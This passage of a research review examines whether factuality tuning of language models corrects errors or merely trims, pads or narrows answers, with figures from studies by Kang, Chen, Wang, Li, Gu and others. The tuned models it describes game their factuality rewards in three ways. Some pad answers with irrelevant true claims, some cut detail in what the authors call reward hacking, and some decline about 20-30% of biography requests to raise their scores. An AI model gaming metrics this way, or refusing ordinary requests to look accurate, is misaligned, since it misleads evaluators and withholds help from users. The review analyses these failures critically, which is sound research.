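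$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The guess does not depend on the content of the question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model falls back on this guess whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

They first tested this on short trivia questions with Llama-2 7B. When they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the model gave that reply no longer depended on familiarity.

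Rewards had a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, a random guess among four options scored better on average (−1.75), and the model guessed. It abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each true claim and took away 3 for each false one. A claim left out scores zero. If $p$ is the chance that a claim is true, stating it scores better on average than leaving it out only when $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, or when $p$ is above 60%.

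Running FActScore on every answer during training would have been too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict the score. A reward model also makes mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, and if it overrates false claims, it encourages more of them. Their standard version learned from scored GPT-3.5 answers. Their "conservative" version learned from scored answers by Llama-2 7B, the same model it was built from. Subjects that were unfamiliar to one were therefore unfamiliar to the other, and mostly came with false claims and low scores, so the reward model learned to be sceptical about them. Online reinforcement learning with each version gave these results:

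| Share of facts that are true | Imitation only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative version stated at least as many true facts as the imitation-only model and far fewer false ones, however unfamiliar the subject. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the imitation-only model gave a town, two character names and the cast, while the other model said only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

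Kang and colleagues count this as a success because they want a model to stay within what it knows, or admit uncertainty, rather than invent something. A reader can look up a missing detail but has no reason to check an invented one that sounds plausible. If the number of true facts also holds steady, the reader loses very little when the model holds back.

Kang and colleagues did not use DPO in their experiments, and the usual score in factuality preference tuning favours leaving out uncertain claims even more than their rewards do. Suppose an answer has nine true claims out of ten, and the model could add another that is 80% likely to be true. Under their rewards, the addition would earn one point on average. Under a score based on the share of true claims, it would lower the expected result from 90% to 89%. Tuning on such scores can therefore discourage claims that are probably true.

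Lin and colleagues saw similar behaviour after DPO. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, their model with ordinary preference training wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the factuality-tuned model wrote a short one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, both models wrote detailed, mostly accurate biographies. Both examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

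A more controlled test comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied how many of the factual claims in the training answers the base model could already recall, while keeping the number of refusals in the training data fixed. A small Qwen model trained only on recallable claims declined 214 of 500 biography requests, and 51.8% of the claims in its other answers were supported. When the training answers had an even mix of recallable and unrecallable claims, the model declined only 13 requests, and the share of supported claims was 39.5%.

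This time restraint reduced the total number of supported claims, to 2,679 with only recallable claims in training, against 4,268 with the even mix. Becker and colleagues attribute the similar gains from their main method to "a more conservative response policy" and warn against reading them as better accuracy at equal coverage.

### A habit tied to one kind of prompt

*Beyond Under-Alignment* reports that models trained only on biographies improved on biographies but gained little or got worse on other kinds of prompt. The paper considers two explanations. In over-alignment, the model learns something irrelevant, such as a tendency to give vague praise, and applies it everywhere. In under-alignment, its behaviour barely changes outside the trained task.

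To tell the readings apart, the researchers fed the tuned model's answers to the untuned model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and counted how often the untuned model ranked the next token lower than the tuned model did. These shifts were less than a third as common on open-ended prompts as on biographies, which points to under-alignment.

The training method makes a narrow effect plausible. Every prompt is a request for the same kind of text, and the labels apply to whole answers, not to single facts. Training can therefore reinforce anything that tends to go with a higher score in biographies, such as plain sentences or a focus on well-documented facts. The small gains that Tian and colleagues found when they trained on one task and tested on the other also fit this account.

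However, the number of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how much accuracy has changed. Correcting 1953 to 1955 may shift a single token, while a plainer style can shift dozens without correcting anything. The researchers also did not examine the models' internals, so their results cannot rule out the kind of internal change that Gu and colleagues propose. They share Tian and colleagues' premise that models have knowledge they don't use, but disagree about how far ordinary preference pairs can bring it out.

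### What each reading predicts

All three readings can be partly true, even of a single answer. The tuned Llama-1's biography of Mukesh Ambani corrected his birthplace and left out his education, and the model might do neither on other kinds of question. But the readings lead to different expectations, which the table sets out. The entries on larger models for restraint and local habit are inferences from the proposed mechanisms, since neither Kang and colleagues nor *Beyond Under-Alignment* predicts the effect of model size.

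| Reading | Claim counts | Other topics | Short questions | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of knowledge | Fewer false claims; as many true ones or more | Gains carry over, perhaps fading with distance | More correct answers | Larger gains, with more knowledge to draw out |
| Restraint | Fewer false claims and less detail, mainly on obscure subjects | Gains carry over wherever the model can detect thin knowledge | Few extra correct answers; more abstention if training rewards it | Smaller cuts in detail, with fewer gaps to avoid |
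| Local habit | Either pattern, but only on the trained kind of prompt | Held-out topics improve; other kinds of prompt barely change | Little change | Gains at any size, with the same narrow reach |

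## Whether models make fewer claims or more accurate ones

Claim counts are the first test of the three readings, and the preprint by Tian and colleagues gave mixed results. Tuning on pairs ranked by FActScore raised the number of true claims above the imitation-only level in all four comparisons, while tuning on pairs ranked by confidence cut it from 13.78 to 10.59 on Llama-1 biographies. In the headline comparison, the tuned Llama-2 made 69% fewer false claims per biography than Llama-2-Chat and 10% fewer true ones, so the gain came mostly from fewer errors. Nearly all the claims in the biographies were about the right person, so the model wasn't raising its score by changing the subject. Later studies did find models changing the subject, as well as answers that became shorter.

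### How preference pairs teach length

DPO learns from any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, including length. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) show how strong this effect can be in *Style-Debiased DPO*, though on short answers. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles so that it memorized much of their content. They then applied DPO to 52,582 pairs in which a reference answer was preferred over the model's own answer. The model's answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs and factually correct in about two-thirds. After standard DPO, the average answer shrank from 28 words to 15, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 56.2% to 54.6%.

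Their remedy reverses the preference in pairs where the rejected answer was correct. These pairs make up two-thirds of the data, so each gets half the weight of a normal pair. The preference for short answers in one group then cancels the preference for long answers in the other, so the model learns mainly from the factual differences. At its best point, this version reached 59.2% accuracy with answers averaging 200 words, because the model began to recall parts of the story before choosing an option.

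They also tried SamPO, an existing method that keeps the pairs unchanged but counts the same number of tokens from each answer in the loss. Accuracy reached 57.3%, but the answers shrank to two words, little more than the letter of the chosen option. Removing length from the formula therefore doesn't guarantee fuller answers. The differences in accuracy are modest, given that repeat runs of the best method varied by almost two points, but the differences in length are far too large to be noise.

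In factuality preference tuning, both answers usually come from the same model, so their lengths differ less. Chen and colleagues nevertheless applied their 10% limit, accepting a pair only if

$$\left|1 - \frac{l_w}{l_l}\right| \le 0.1,$$

where $l_w$ is the length of the preferred answer and $l_l$ that of the rejected one. A preferred answer of 300 words could be paired only with a rejected answer of about 273 to 333 words. The preferred answer's precision also had to be more than 10 percentage points higher. From the pairs that met both conditions, the researchers took the one with the widest gap in precision. About 4,000 prompts yielded 3,700 pairs, so the rule cost them few prompts.

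Training on pairs of answers matched for length removes the easiest way for a model to reduce its errors, which is to write less. The model can still learn to fill the same space with easier facts. Two 300-word answers can also contain very different numbers of claims.

### More true claims, but worse answers

Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, reasoning at length before each answer, and trained it to imitate the most precise. They then applied either DPO or online reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six test sets. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the original model's and chose whichever followed the instruction better.

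| Model | Precision | True claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation of its most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then length-matched DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The imitation step had no length limit, and the number of true claims fell by a quarter. DPO raised that number to slightly above the untrained model's level. It also cut the error rate to 32.2%, from 55.0% in the untrained model, a relative reduction of 41%. The published figures imply roughly 10 to 12 false claims per answer, down from 22. But Chen and colleagues give no results for DPO without length matching, so it is unclear how much of the recovery in true claims was due to the matching.

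By the two counts, this looks like correction. Yet GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers in only 37.8% of comparisons. The average also hides differences between the test sets. True claims fell from 36.8 to 32.4 on LongFact and from 30.7 to 26.6 on FAVA, but more than doubled on Factory-Hard, from 7.8 to 16.4. (The untrained model's six published counts average 24.1, not 23.5, so the overall gain from DPO is nearer 7% than 9%.)

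Factory-Hard is a set of difficult prompts that people have checked. On these prompts, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 10.9 true claims at 22.3% precision. The tuned model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 16.4 true claims at 50.9% precision. The tuned model may have switched to easier facts, which seems likelier than 3,700 training pairs enabling it to recall more hard facts than a model over 80 times its size. GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's answers in only 30.1% of comparisons on Factory-Hard, the lowest share among the six prompt sets.

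DPO can target factuality without reducing general quality. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports that helpfulness held steady or rose in six of seven models and fell slightly in the seventh, Qwen3-8B.

### What happens when the reward ignores relevance

Chen and colleagues' experiments with online reinforcement learning show more directly where the extra claims come from. For an answer with $F$ true claims out of $T$, the reward is

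$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the untrained model's answer}].$$

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than the untrained model's. Answers in the wrong format score −1.

The extra 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that it also makes the term rise with the number of claims at a given precision. With no false claims, an answer scores 0.5 if it has one true claim and 0.95 if it has 20. Even the "precision only" reward therefore discourages very short answers.

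The researchers trained versions with different terms switched on:

| Reward | Precision | True claims | False claims | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
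| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding both precision and detail gave the highest precision. The model made 63% more true claims than before training and less than half as many false ones, but GPT-4o rated its answers the lowest. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

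The answer about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes is an extreme case. Suppose such an answer makes 20 true claims, one about Wildes and 19 about the law, and no false ones. Its precision is 100%. An answer with ten true claims about his career and two false ones has lower precision, fewer true claims and more false ones, but a reader would learn much more about Wildes from it.

Adding the quality term reduced true claims by about one per answer and precision by 1.6 points, but it raised the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred from 43.5% to 54.4%. With a large weight on detail, the model made 88% more true claims than before training, but GPT-4o again preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not.

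These results also help explain why online reinforcement learning did better than DPO. The DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone, so the fairest comparison is with the online model trained on the precision-only reward, which scored 43.5% against 37.8% for DPO. That difference accounts for about 6 points of the 17-point gap between DPO and the main online model, and the other 11 came from adding the quality term. Chen and colleagues did not try DPO on pairs ranked by both precision and quality.

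GPT-4o compared answers as a whole, so a low preference share could partly reflect style or layout as well as relevance. Both the training reward and the final scores came from versions of VeriScore, though with different underlying models, and no people checked the answers.

Amatya and colleagues have since retrained a model with the online method, using a tenth of the original optimization. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A run this short can't refute the original result. But 36% of the model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. For all the tested methods that still gave long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points.

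A single answer can combine correction, omission and padding. In its answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained Llama gave the founding year as 1738 and the founder as a physician. The model trained for precision and quality gave the correct year, 1736, and described the hospital's origin as an almshouse. It left out two errors from the first answer, a wrong name for the founder of the psychiatric ward and an invented figure for emergency visits. It also added the hospital's address, then repeated it under a separate heading with the remark that the location made the hospital easily accessible. The repeated address and the corrected year affect the claim counts in much the same way.

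### Shorter answers and refusals

An all-or-nothing reward pushes in the other direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting errors and for giving little information.

That last penalty is too small to make adding claims worth the risk. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A bare answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, so it scores 0.57 on average after the full 0.2 penalty. A detailed answer with 20 claims is entirely correct 36% of the time, so it scores 0.36 on average, even with no penalty.

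Wang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, by online reinforcement learning. The grader checked only the final answer in one version and a summary of the model's reasoning in the other. They tested each version on 100 biography prompts from FActScore and 100 prompts from LongFact, and Gemini-2.5-Pro checked the claims by web search.

They report the average number of claims per answer and the share of claims that were correct across all answers combined, so multiplying the two gives the average number of true claims per answer. For Qwen3-4B on biographies, the first version raised the share of correct claims from 28.7% to 52.2% but cut total claims from 16.6 to 5.2 per answer, so true claims fell from 4.8 to 2.7. The second version made 8.0 claims per answer, and 75.7% were correct, so true claims rose to 6.1. The table gives true and false claims per answer, with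 the share of correct claims in brackets.

| Model and prompts | Before training | Final answer checked | Reasoning summary checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 / 11.8 (28.7%) | 2.7 / 2.5 (52.2%) | 6.1 / 1.9 (75.7%) |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 / 2.3 (89.9%) | 10.8 / 0.4 (96.2%) | 14.3 / 0.4 (97.3%) |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 / 15.9 (19.1%) | 3.1 / 6.5 (32.7%) | 3.1 / 8.2 (27.2%) |
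| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 / 3.6 (84.7%) | 14.4 / 1.5 (90.5%) | 14.5 / 1.4 (91.2%) |

True claims fell in seven of the eight comparisons. Whether removing false claims justified that loss depends on how accurate the model already was. On biographies, the first version of Qwen3-4B lost about two true claims and more than nine false ones, a trade-off many readers would accept. On LongFact, where nine in ten claims were already correct, it lost about five true claims for every false one removed.

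The exception is Qwen3-4B with its reasoning summary checked, which appears to show better recall, though part of the gain may come from refusals. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained Qwen3-4B models declined about 30% of the biography prompts, and MiMo about 20%. If a model declines to write about the people it would describe least accurately, its share of correct claims rises even if its other biographies stay the same. The same setup did not raise MiMo's true claims, so this single result from 100 prompts is weak evidence of correction.

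Refusals distort another of the study's measures even more. The share of answers with no errors rose from 5% to 44% for Qwen3-4B, but Wang and colleagues count refusals as error-free. Refusals made up about 30 of those 44 percentage points, so only about 14% of prompts got an actual biography without errors.

Wang and colleagues describe the overly brief answers as reward hacking and tried two further remedies. The first rewarded answers that a language model judged more informative than the untrained model's. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized the false claims in longer answers. The second rewarded the ratio of the number of claims in the new answer to the number in the old one, up to a maximum of 1. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the options on all three long-answer tests. The ratio counts false claims as well as true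 ones, so it encourages the model to put false ones back.

DPO can also shorten answers considerably. Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO cut the total number of claims on Biography by 43%.

### Rewards based on a list of facts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reward completeness without rewarding every true statement. For each training prompt, they had the untrained model write eight answers, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones. Removing duplicates and unimportant items left about 11 facts per prompt for the 14-billion-parameter model.

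During training, software marks each fact on this checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradicted} + \text{missing}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradicted}}$$

A third reward, for truthfulness, also covers claims outside the list. It comes from a model that the researchers trained to predict whether a claim is true, so online training needs no searches. The untrained model had stated every item on the list at least once in eight attempts. The recall reward therefore trains a model to state reliably what it already states sometimes, which should be possible under the first reading of factuality tuning.

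The main tests used a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. The LongWiki test set contains questions built from Wikipedia articles. The recall score in the table uses VeriScore's formula, with a target of 32 true claims for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact. The last column gives GPT-4.1's preferences on LongFact, based on both factuality and comprehensiveness.

| Training | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | Preferred to starting model |
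|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 53.2% | 0.403 | 76.0% | – |
| DPO, FActScore pairs | 0.502 | 53.8% | 0.407 | 76.5% | 47.2% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by the new rewards | 0.505 | 58.4% | 0.432 | 77.9% | 56.9% |
| Online, FActScore | 0.472 | 64.7% | 0.406 | 78.0% | 29.6% |
| Online, FActScore and number of claims | 0.616 | 56.8% | 0.652 | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Online, new rewards | 0.663 | 59.7% | 0.668 | 78.3% | 79.3% |

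Training on FActScore sometimes lowered recall in Li and colleagues' experiments, but not as consistently as they say when they describe it as sacrificing recall for precision. Online training on FActScore lowered recall on LongWiki by about one true claim per answer and left it almost unchanged on LongFact. DPO on FActScore pairs barely changed recall or precision on either set, although the researchers had paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers.

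Ranking the DPO pairs by the new rewards did better, raising precision on LongWiki by five points with no loss of recall. GPT-4.1 preferred the new answers more than half the time. This is the study's clearest sign that the choice of ranking, and not just the switch to online training, affects what a model learns.

Li and colleagues found a more extreme trade-off when they trained a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of the rewards. With truthfulness as the only factual reward, LongWiki precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369, and the number of true claims per answer fell from about 21 to 12. On FActScore alone, this version would have ranked first, at 69.6%. GPT-4.1 preferred its LongFact answers to the original model's in only 36.8% of comparisons.

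Training with the checklist rewards alone had the opposite effect. Recall was 0.678 and precision was 42.4%, slightly lower than before training. The mixture the researchers chose, which gave truthfulness half the weight, had a recall of 0.681 and a precision of 55.2%.

More detailed answers can also contain more false claims, even when the error rate falls. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an existing chatbot, LongFact precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8% and recall from 0.412 to 0.686. These averages suggest about 26 true and 7 false claims per answer before training, and about 44 true and 10 false ones after it.

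### Telling correction from omission and padding

The training signal largely explains which pattern appears. Rewarding truthfulness alone, or only answers with no errors, tends to make models omit claims, and refuse to answer if they have learned to decline. Rewarding the number of true claims encourages padding. Length-matched DPO on precision avoids the shortest answers, but its low preference scores suggest that it still allows padding. The best evidence of correction so far comes from combining a checklist with a truthfulness reward.

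Even that evidence is incomplete, because Li and colleagues used their checklists only in training. Their test scores count any true claim towards recall, however trivial. Using a fixed list in the test as well would distinguish the three patterns. Suppose a list contains 20 facts that a good answer should include, and a model's original answer gets 10 right, contradicts 4 and leaves out 6:

| Answer | Right | Contradicted | Missing | True claims not on the list |
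|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Correction | 14 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Omission | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Padding | 10 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

The last three answers all have perfect precision if they make no other false claims. The padded one makes the most true claims, 24, but covers no more of the list than the answer that left the errors out.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall in this way, against a reference set of facts for each prompt. It also divides the number of claims in an answer by the number of reference facts. A model that covers more facts only by making many more claims will have a high ratio. Among the existing models tested, GPT-4o-mini had the best precision and came close to the highest recall with a much lower ratio than its rivals. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gained recall through longer, less precise answers. Comparing a model's scores before and after factuality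 tuning would show whether its extra claims covered enough additional reference facts to be worthwhile.

A list drawn from the untuned model's answers, like Li and colleagues' checklists, would show only how tuning affects facts the model could already produce. If the tuned model reliably states facts that the untuned model produced in only one or two of eight attempts, tuning has improved its use of existing knowledge. If those facts disappear along with the false claims, the model has become more cautious.

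An easier check is to compare only the first ten claims of each answer. This would stop a model from scoring higher by leaving out the less accurate claims that tend to come late in a biography. Researchers could also limit the comparison to prompts that both models answered, so that refusals don't change the mix of subjects. Neither step would detect a switch to easier facts within the first ten claims.

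*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) offers another filter for the most trivial claims, designed for models that answer from retrieved documents. It checks each sentence against the question alone and removes those that add nothing to it. This would catch an answer that restates the question, but not one that responds to a question about Leon Wildes with 19 accurate sentences about immigration law. Only a test of relevance or a list of facts about Wildes would catch that.

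## Whether gains reach other long-form topics and open-ended prompts

Most of the reductions so far were measured on test prompts that closely resemble the training prompts. Two kinds of test check whether a tuned model is also more accurate on other requests. A held-out topic test uses a new subject but a familiar kind of request. For example, a model trained on biographies of Tom Cruise and other celebrities has to write one of Tom Hanks. An out-of-domain test changes the kind of request or the subject area, so the same model might have to explain the history of the Panama Canal.

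The 58% and 40% reductions both come from held-out topics. All three interpretations of factuality tuning are consistent with gains there, but they have different implications for out-of-domain tests. If tuning only teaches a habit tied to one kind of prompt, gains on those tests should be close to zero.

### New topics, same kind of question

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with factuality data from 19 broad topics and tested it on both those topics and 19 held-out ones. The prompts ask about specific people, places, events and other objects within each topic. Their method is closely related to factuality preference tuning, but it labels single answers and sentences as good or bad instead of pairing answers.

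| Training | Trained topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.97 | 61.36 |
| Ordinary preference data only | 69.45 | 68.23 |
| With factuality data from 19 topics | 76.49 | 72.23 |

Compared with ordinary preference data, the factuality data added 7.0 points to the score on trained topics and 4.0 on held-out ones, so more than half of the gain carried over. However, the score combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 100, so it also rises when a model writes more. In the main experiment, the full method doubled the number of claims per answer, from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Huang and Chen don't report precision separately for held-out topics, so the gain there may mostly reflect longer answers.

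Gu and colleagues also tested on ANAH questions about topics absent from the training set. The error rate fell by 56% when graded by ANAH-v2 but by only 8% when graded by FActScore. Because graders can differ this much, comparisons between gains on familiar and unfamiliar prompts are safest when the same grader scored both.

### Trained on biographies, tested on open-ended prompts

*Beyond Under-Alignment* gives the clearest test of narrow training. The researchers trained two chatbots, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only on biographies of famous people. They took the names from a public popularity ranking and scored each model's answers with FActScore to rank them, which produced about 2,700 preference pairs per model. They then tested the models on biographies of 44 other people and on 100 FAVA prompts, such as a request to explain the company Hypermarcas, including its industry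 and key person.

To check that the results didn't depend on DPO alone, they also tried four related algorithms:

- **RSO** replaces the logistic function in DPO's loss with one that stops rewarding the model once the preferred answer is far enough ahead.
- **CPO** drops the frozen copy of the model and adds a term for imitating the preferred answer.
- **KTO** works from labels of single answers as desirable or undesirable, although the researchers used a simplified version.
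- **IPO** aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, to avoid overfitting to the pairs.

With DPO, Llama-3's score rose from 86.37% to 91.94% on biographies and from 69.14% to 72.32% on FAVA. Llama-2's rose from 82.11% to 87.35% on biographies and from 60.37% to 62.37% on FAVA. The table gives all the scores as error rates, with the relative change in brackets.

| Training | Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2, FAVA | Llama-3, biographies | Llama-3, FAVA |
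|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 39.6% | 13.6% | 30.9% |
| DPO | 12.7% (−29%) | 37.6% (−5%) | 8.1% (−41%) | 27.7% (−10%) |
| RSO | 12.4% (−31%) | 37.8% (−5%) | 10.2% (−25%) | 29.1% (−6%) |
| CPO | 10.9% (−39%) | 37.7% (−5%) | 8.8% (−36%) | 28.6% (−7%) |
| KTO | 17.1% (−4%) | 38.8% (−2%) | 13.8% (+1%) | 30.8% (0%) |
| IPO | 14.3% (−20%) | 35.7% (−10%) | 17.2% (+26%) | 31.9% (+3%) |

DPO's relative reduction in errors was four to six times as large on biographies as on FAVA. The gap is smaller in percentage points. Llama-3's error rate fell by 5.6 points on biographies and 3.2 on FAVA, so over half of the point gain carried over. The relative reduction is much smaller on FAVA partly because the models made more than twice as many errors there before DPO.

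After DPO, both models made more true claims and fewer false ones on FAVA, so the gains didn't come from shorter answers. Llama-3's average number of true claims per answer rose from 27.0 to 29.2, while false claims fell from 12.0 to 10.8. Llama-2's counts changed by smaller amounts.

Gains this small could be due to chance, because the test had only 100 prompts and the paper gives no margins of error. The error rate on FAVA did fall in nine of the ten runs, and the exception, IPO on Llama-3, also did worse on biographies. But the runs share training pairs and test prompts, so they are not independent confirmations.

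The researchers summarise out-of-domain performance as rising minimally or falling. The serious losses were on short questions, so "a small gain" describes the results on open-ended prompts more fairly.

### How much the tuned models changed

The researchers use their count of shifted tokens to explain the small gains. For example, if the tuned model writes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955, but the untuned model would have ranked "1953" first and "1955" second at that point, the token has shifted by one place.

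Such shifts were about a third as common in Llama-2's FAVA answers as in its biographies, which led to the diagnosis of under-alignment. If training on biographies had instead taught the model a harmful pattern that it applied everywhere, its wording on FAVA should have changed more.

The size of the gain fits this account fairly well. With DPO, Llama-2 improved by 2.0 points on FAVA and 5.2 on biographies, so the FAVA gain was 38% as large. The model also changed about a third as much on open-ended prompts as on biographies, so the smaller gain looks like a weaker form of the same effect. The researchers didn't apply the analysis to short questions, where accuracy fell sharply, and too little change could hardly explain that fall.

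The researchers blame labels that cover whole paragraphs, so their remedy, APEFT, adds preference pairs about single facts. They extract facts from the training biographies and ask the model several times whether each one is true. If the model's answers conflict, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

Under all five algorithms, adding 2,063 such pairs raised Llama-2's FAVA score (by 2.4 points on average) and lowered Llama-3's (by 2.7). The paper reports an average improvement of 3.45%, but that figure also covers biographies and two tests of short questions, so it doesn't show the difference between the models on FAVA. If coarse labels were the main obstacle, finer ones should have helped both models on FAVA.

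### Trained on varied questions, tested on biographies

Gu and colleagues tested the opposite direction. Their training set has 8,046 ANAH questions about people, events, places and things, and their out-of-domain test asks for biographies of 183 people. Since some training questions are also about people, the test changes the form of the request more than the subject.

The Mask-DPO paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its sentence-level variant of DPO. It compared this with Tian and colleagues' method, which ranks whole answers by FActScore, on the same model. It graded all the biographies with FActScore.

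| Model | True claims | False claims | Score | Relative reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% | – |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% | 11% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% | 13% |

The improvement was measured with a grader that was not used to rank Mask-DPO's training pairs. It is also larger than the 8% reduction measured with FActScore on ANAH's own test questions, so this result shows no sign that gains fade on a new kind of request.

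Much of Mask-DPO's improvement came from making fewer claims. On average, its biographies had about 16 fewer false claims and 5 fewer true ones. Deleting 21 claims at random from the original biographies would have removed about 14 false ones and 7 true ones, so Mask-DPO did only slightly better than random deletion. Ending the biographies earlier could explain that difference, since later claims tend to be less accurate.

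Tian and colleagues' method scored only 1.4 points lower than Mask-DPO and kept almost all the true claims. Roughly nine in ten of the claims it lost were false. Mask-DPO made nearly four fewer true claims per biography than Tian and colleagues' method. Mask-DPO's score came close to the 40.47% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the larger model made almost twice as many true claims.

Huang and Chen found a gain on biographies without this loss of detail. After they trained Llama-3-8B on their 38 topics and on ordinary preference data, its error rate on biographies fell from 45.0% to 37.2%, a relative reduction of 17%. The reduction was 23% on the kind of question used in training. Claims per biography rose from 50.6 to 55.7, which implies about seven more true claims and two fewer false ones. But some training prompts probably asked about people, and part of the gain may come from the ordinary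 preference data.

Gemma-2B did less well. Its error rate on biographies fell by only 6%, while its answers nearly doubled in length, so the average number of false claims per biography rose from about 12 before training to about 21 after.

### More topics or more questions about each

Gu and colleagues also asked what kind of training data produces gains on held-out topics. Their full training set covers 2,682 topics with three questions each. They reduced it either by dropping topics or by keeping every topic and dropping questions. The table gives ANAH-v2 scores on the ANAH test questions, where the untuned model scored 49.19%.

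| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| 5,364 | 71.56% | 73.03% |
| 8,046 (full set) | 77.53% | 77.53% |

They conclude that adding topics is more effective, partly because each step raises the score by more in the first column. That comparison is misleading because both columns end with the same model, so the one that starts lower must rise more. It is better to compare across a row. With 2,682 questions, spreading them over three times as many topics raised the score by 4.0 points. With 5,364, covering more topics raised it by 1.5 points.

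A wider variety of topics helped, and so did asking more questions about the same topics. Going from one question per topic to three added 8.5 points.

### Near and far topics

If the graph hypothesis is right, training on topics close to the test topics should help more than training on distant ones. To test this, Gu and colleagues measured closeness using Llama-3.1-8B's internal representation of each topic. They grouped the training topics by their closest test topic and split each group into a nearer and a farther half. They then trained one model on the nearer halves and another on the farther halves.

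The near model scored 73.43% and the far model 68.94%, a difference of 4.49 points. With a random split of the topics, the two models differed by about half a point. Splits based on distances from other models' representations also produced small gaps, 0.22 points for InternLM2-7B's and 0.85 for OpenAI's. Training InternLM2-7B gave a similar pattern, with a gap of 2.43 points when the split used its own representations and 0.77 when the split was random.

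Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that each model has its own map of topics, along which corrections spread. The result is suggestive, but there are reasons for caution:

- **One random split is a weak measure of noise.** The random halves happened to score 70.60% and 71.11%. Yet the halves chosen with InternLM2-7B's distances, which made no useful distinction, both scored about 69%. Runs that ought to be equivalent can therefore differ by about two points.
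- **The near model wrote less.** Its answers to the test questions contained 682 sentences in total, 500 of them free of hallucination. The far model wrote 834, of which 568 were free of hallucination. Training on near topics gave a higher score but fewer good sentences.
- **Distance between questions had almost no effect.** When the researchers grouped whole questions instead of topics, the gap was 0.23 points. They infer that the map consists of topics, not questions. But a question usually names its topic, so one might have expected at least part of the effect to survive.

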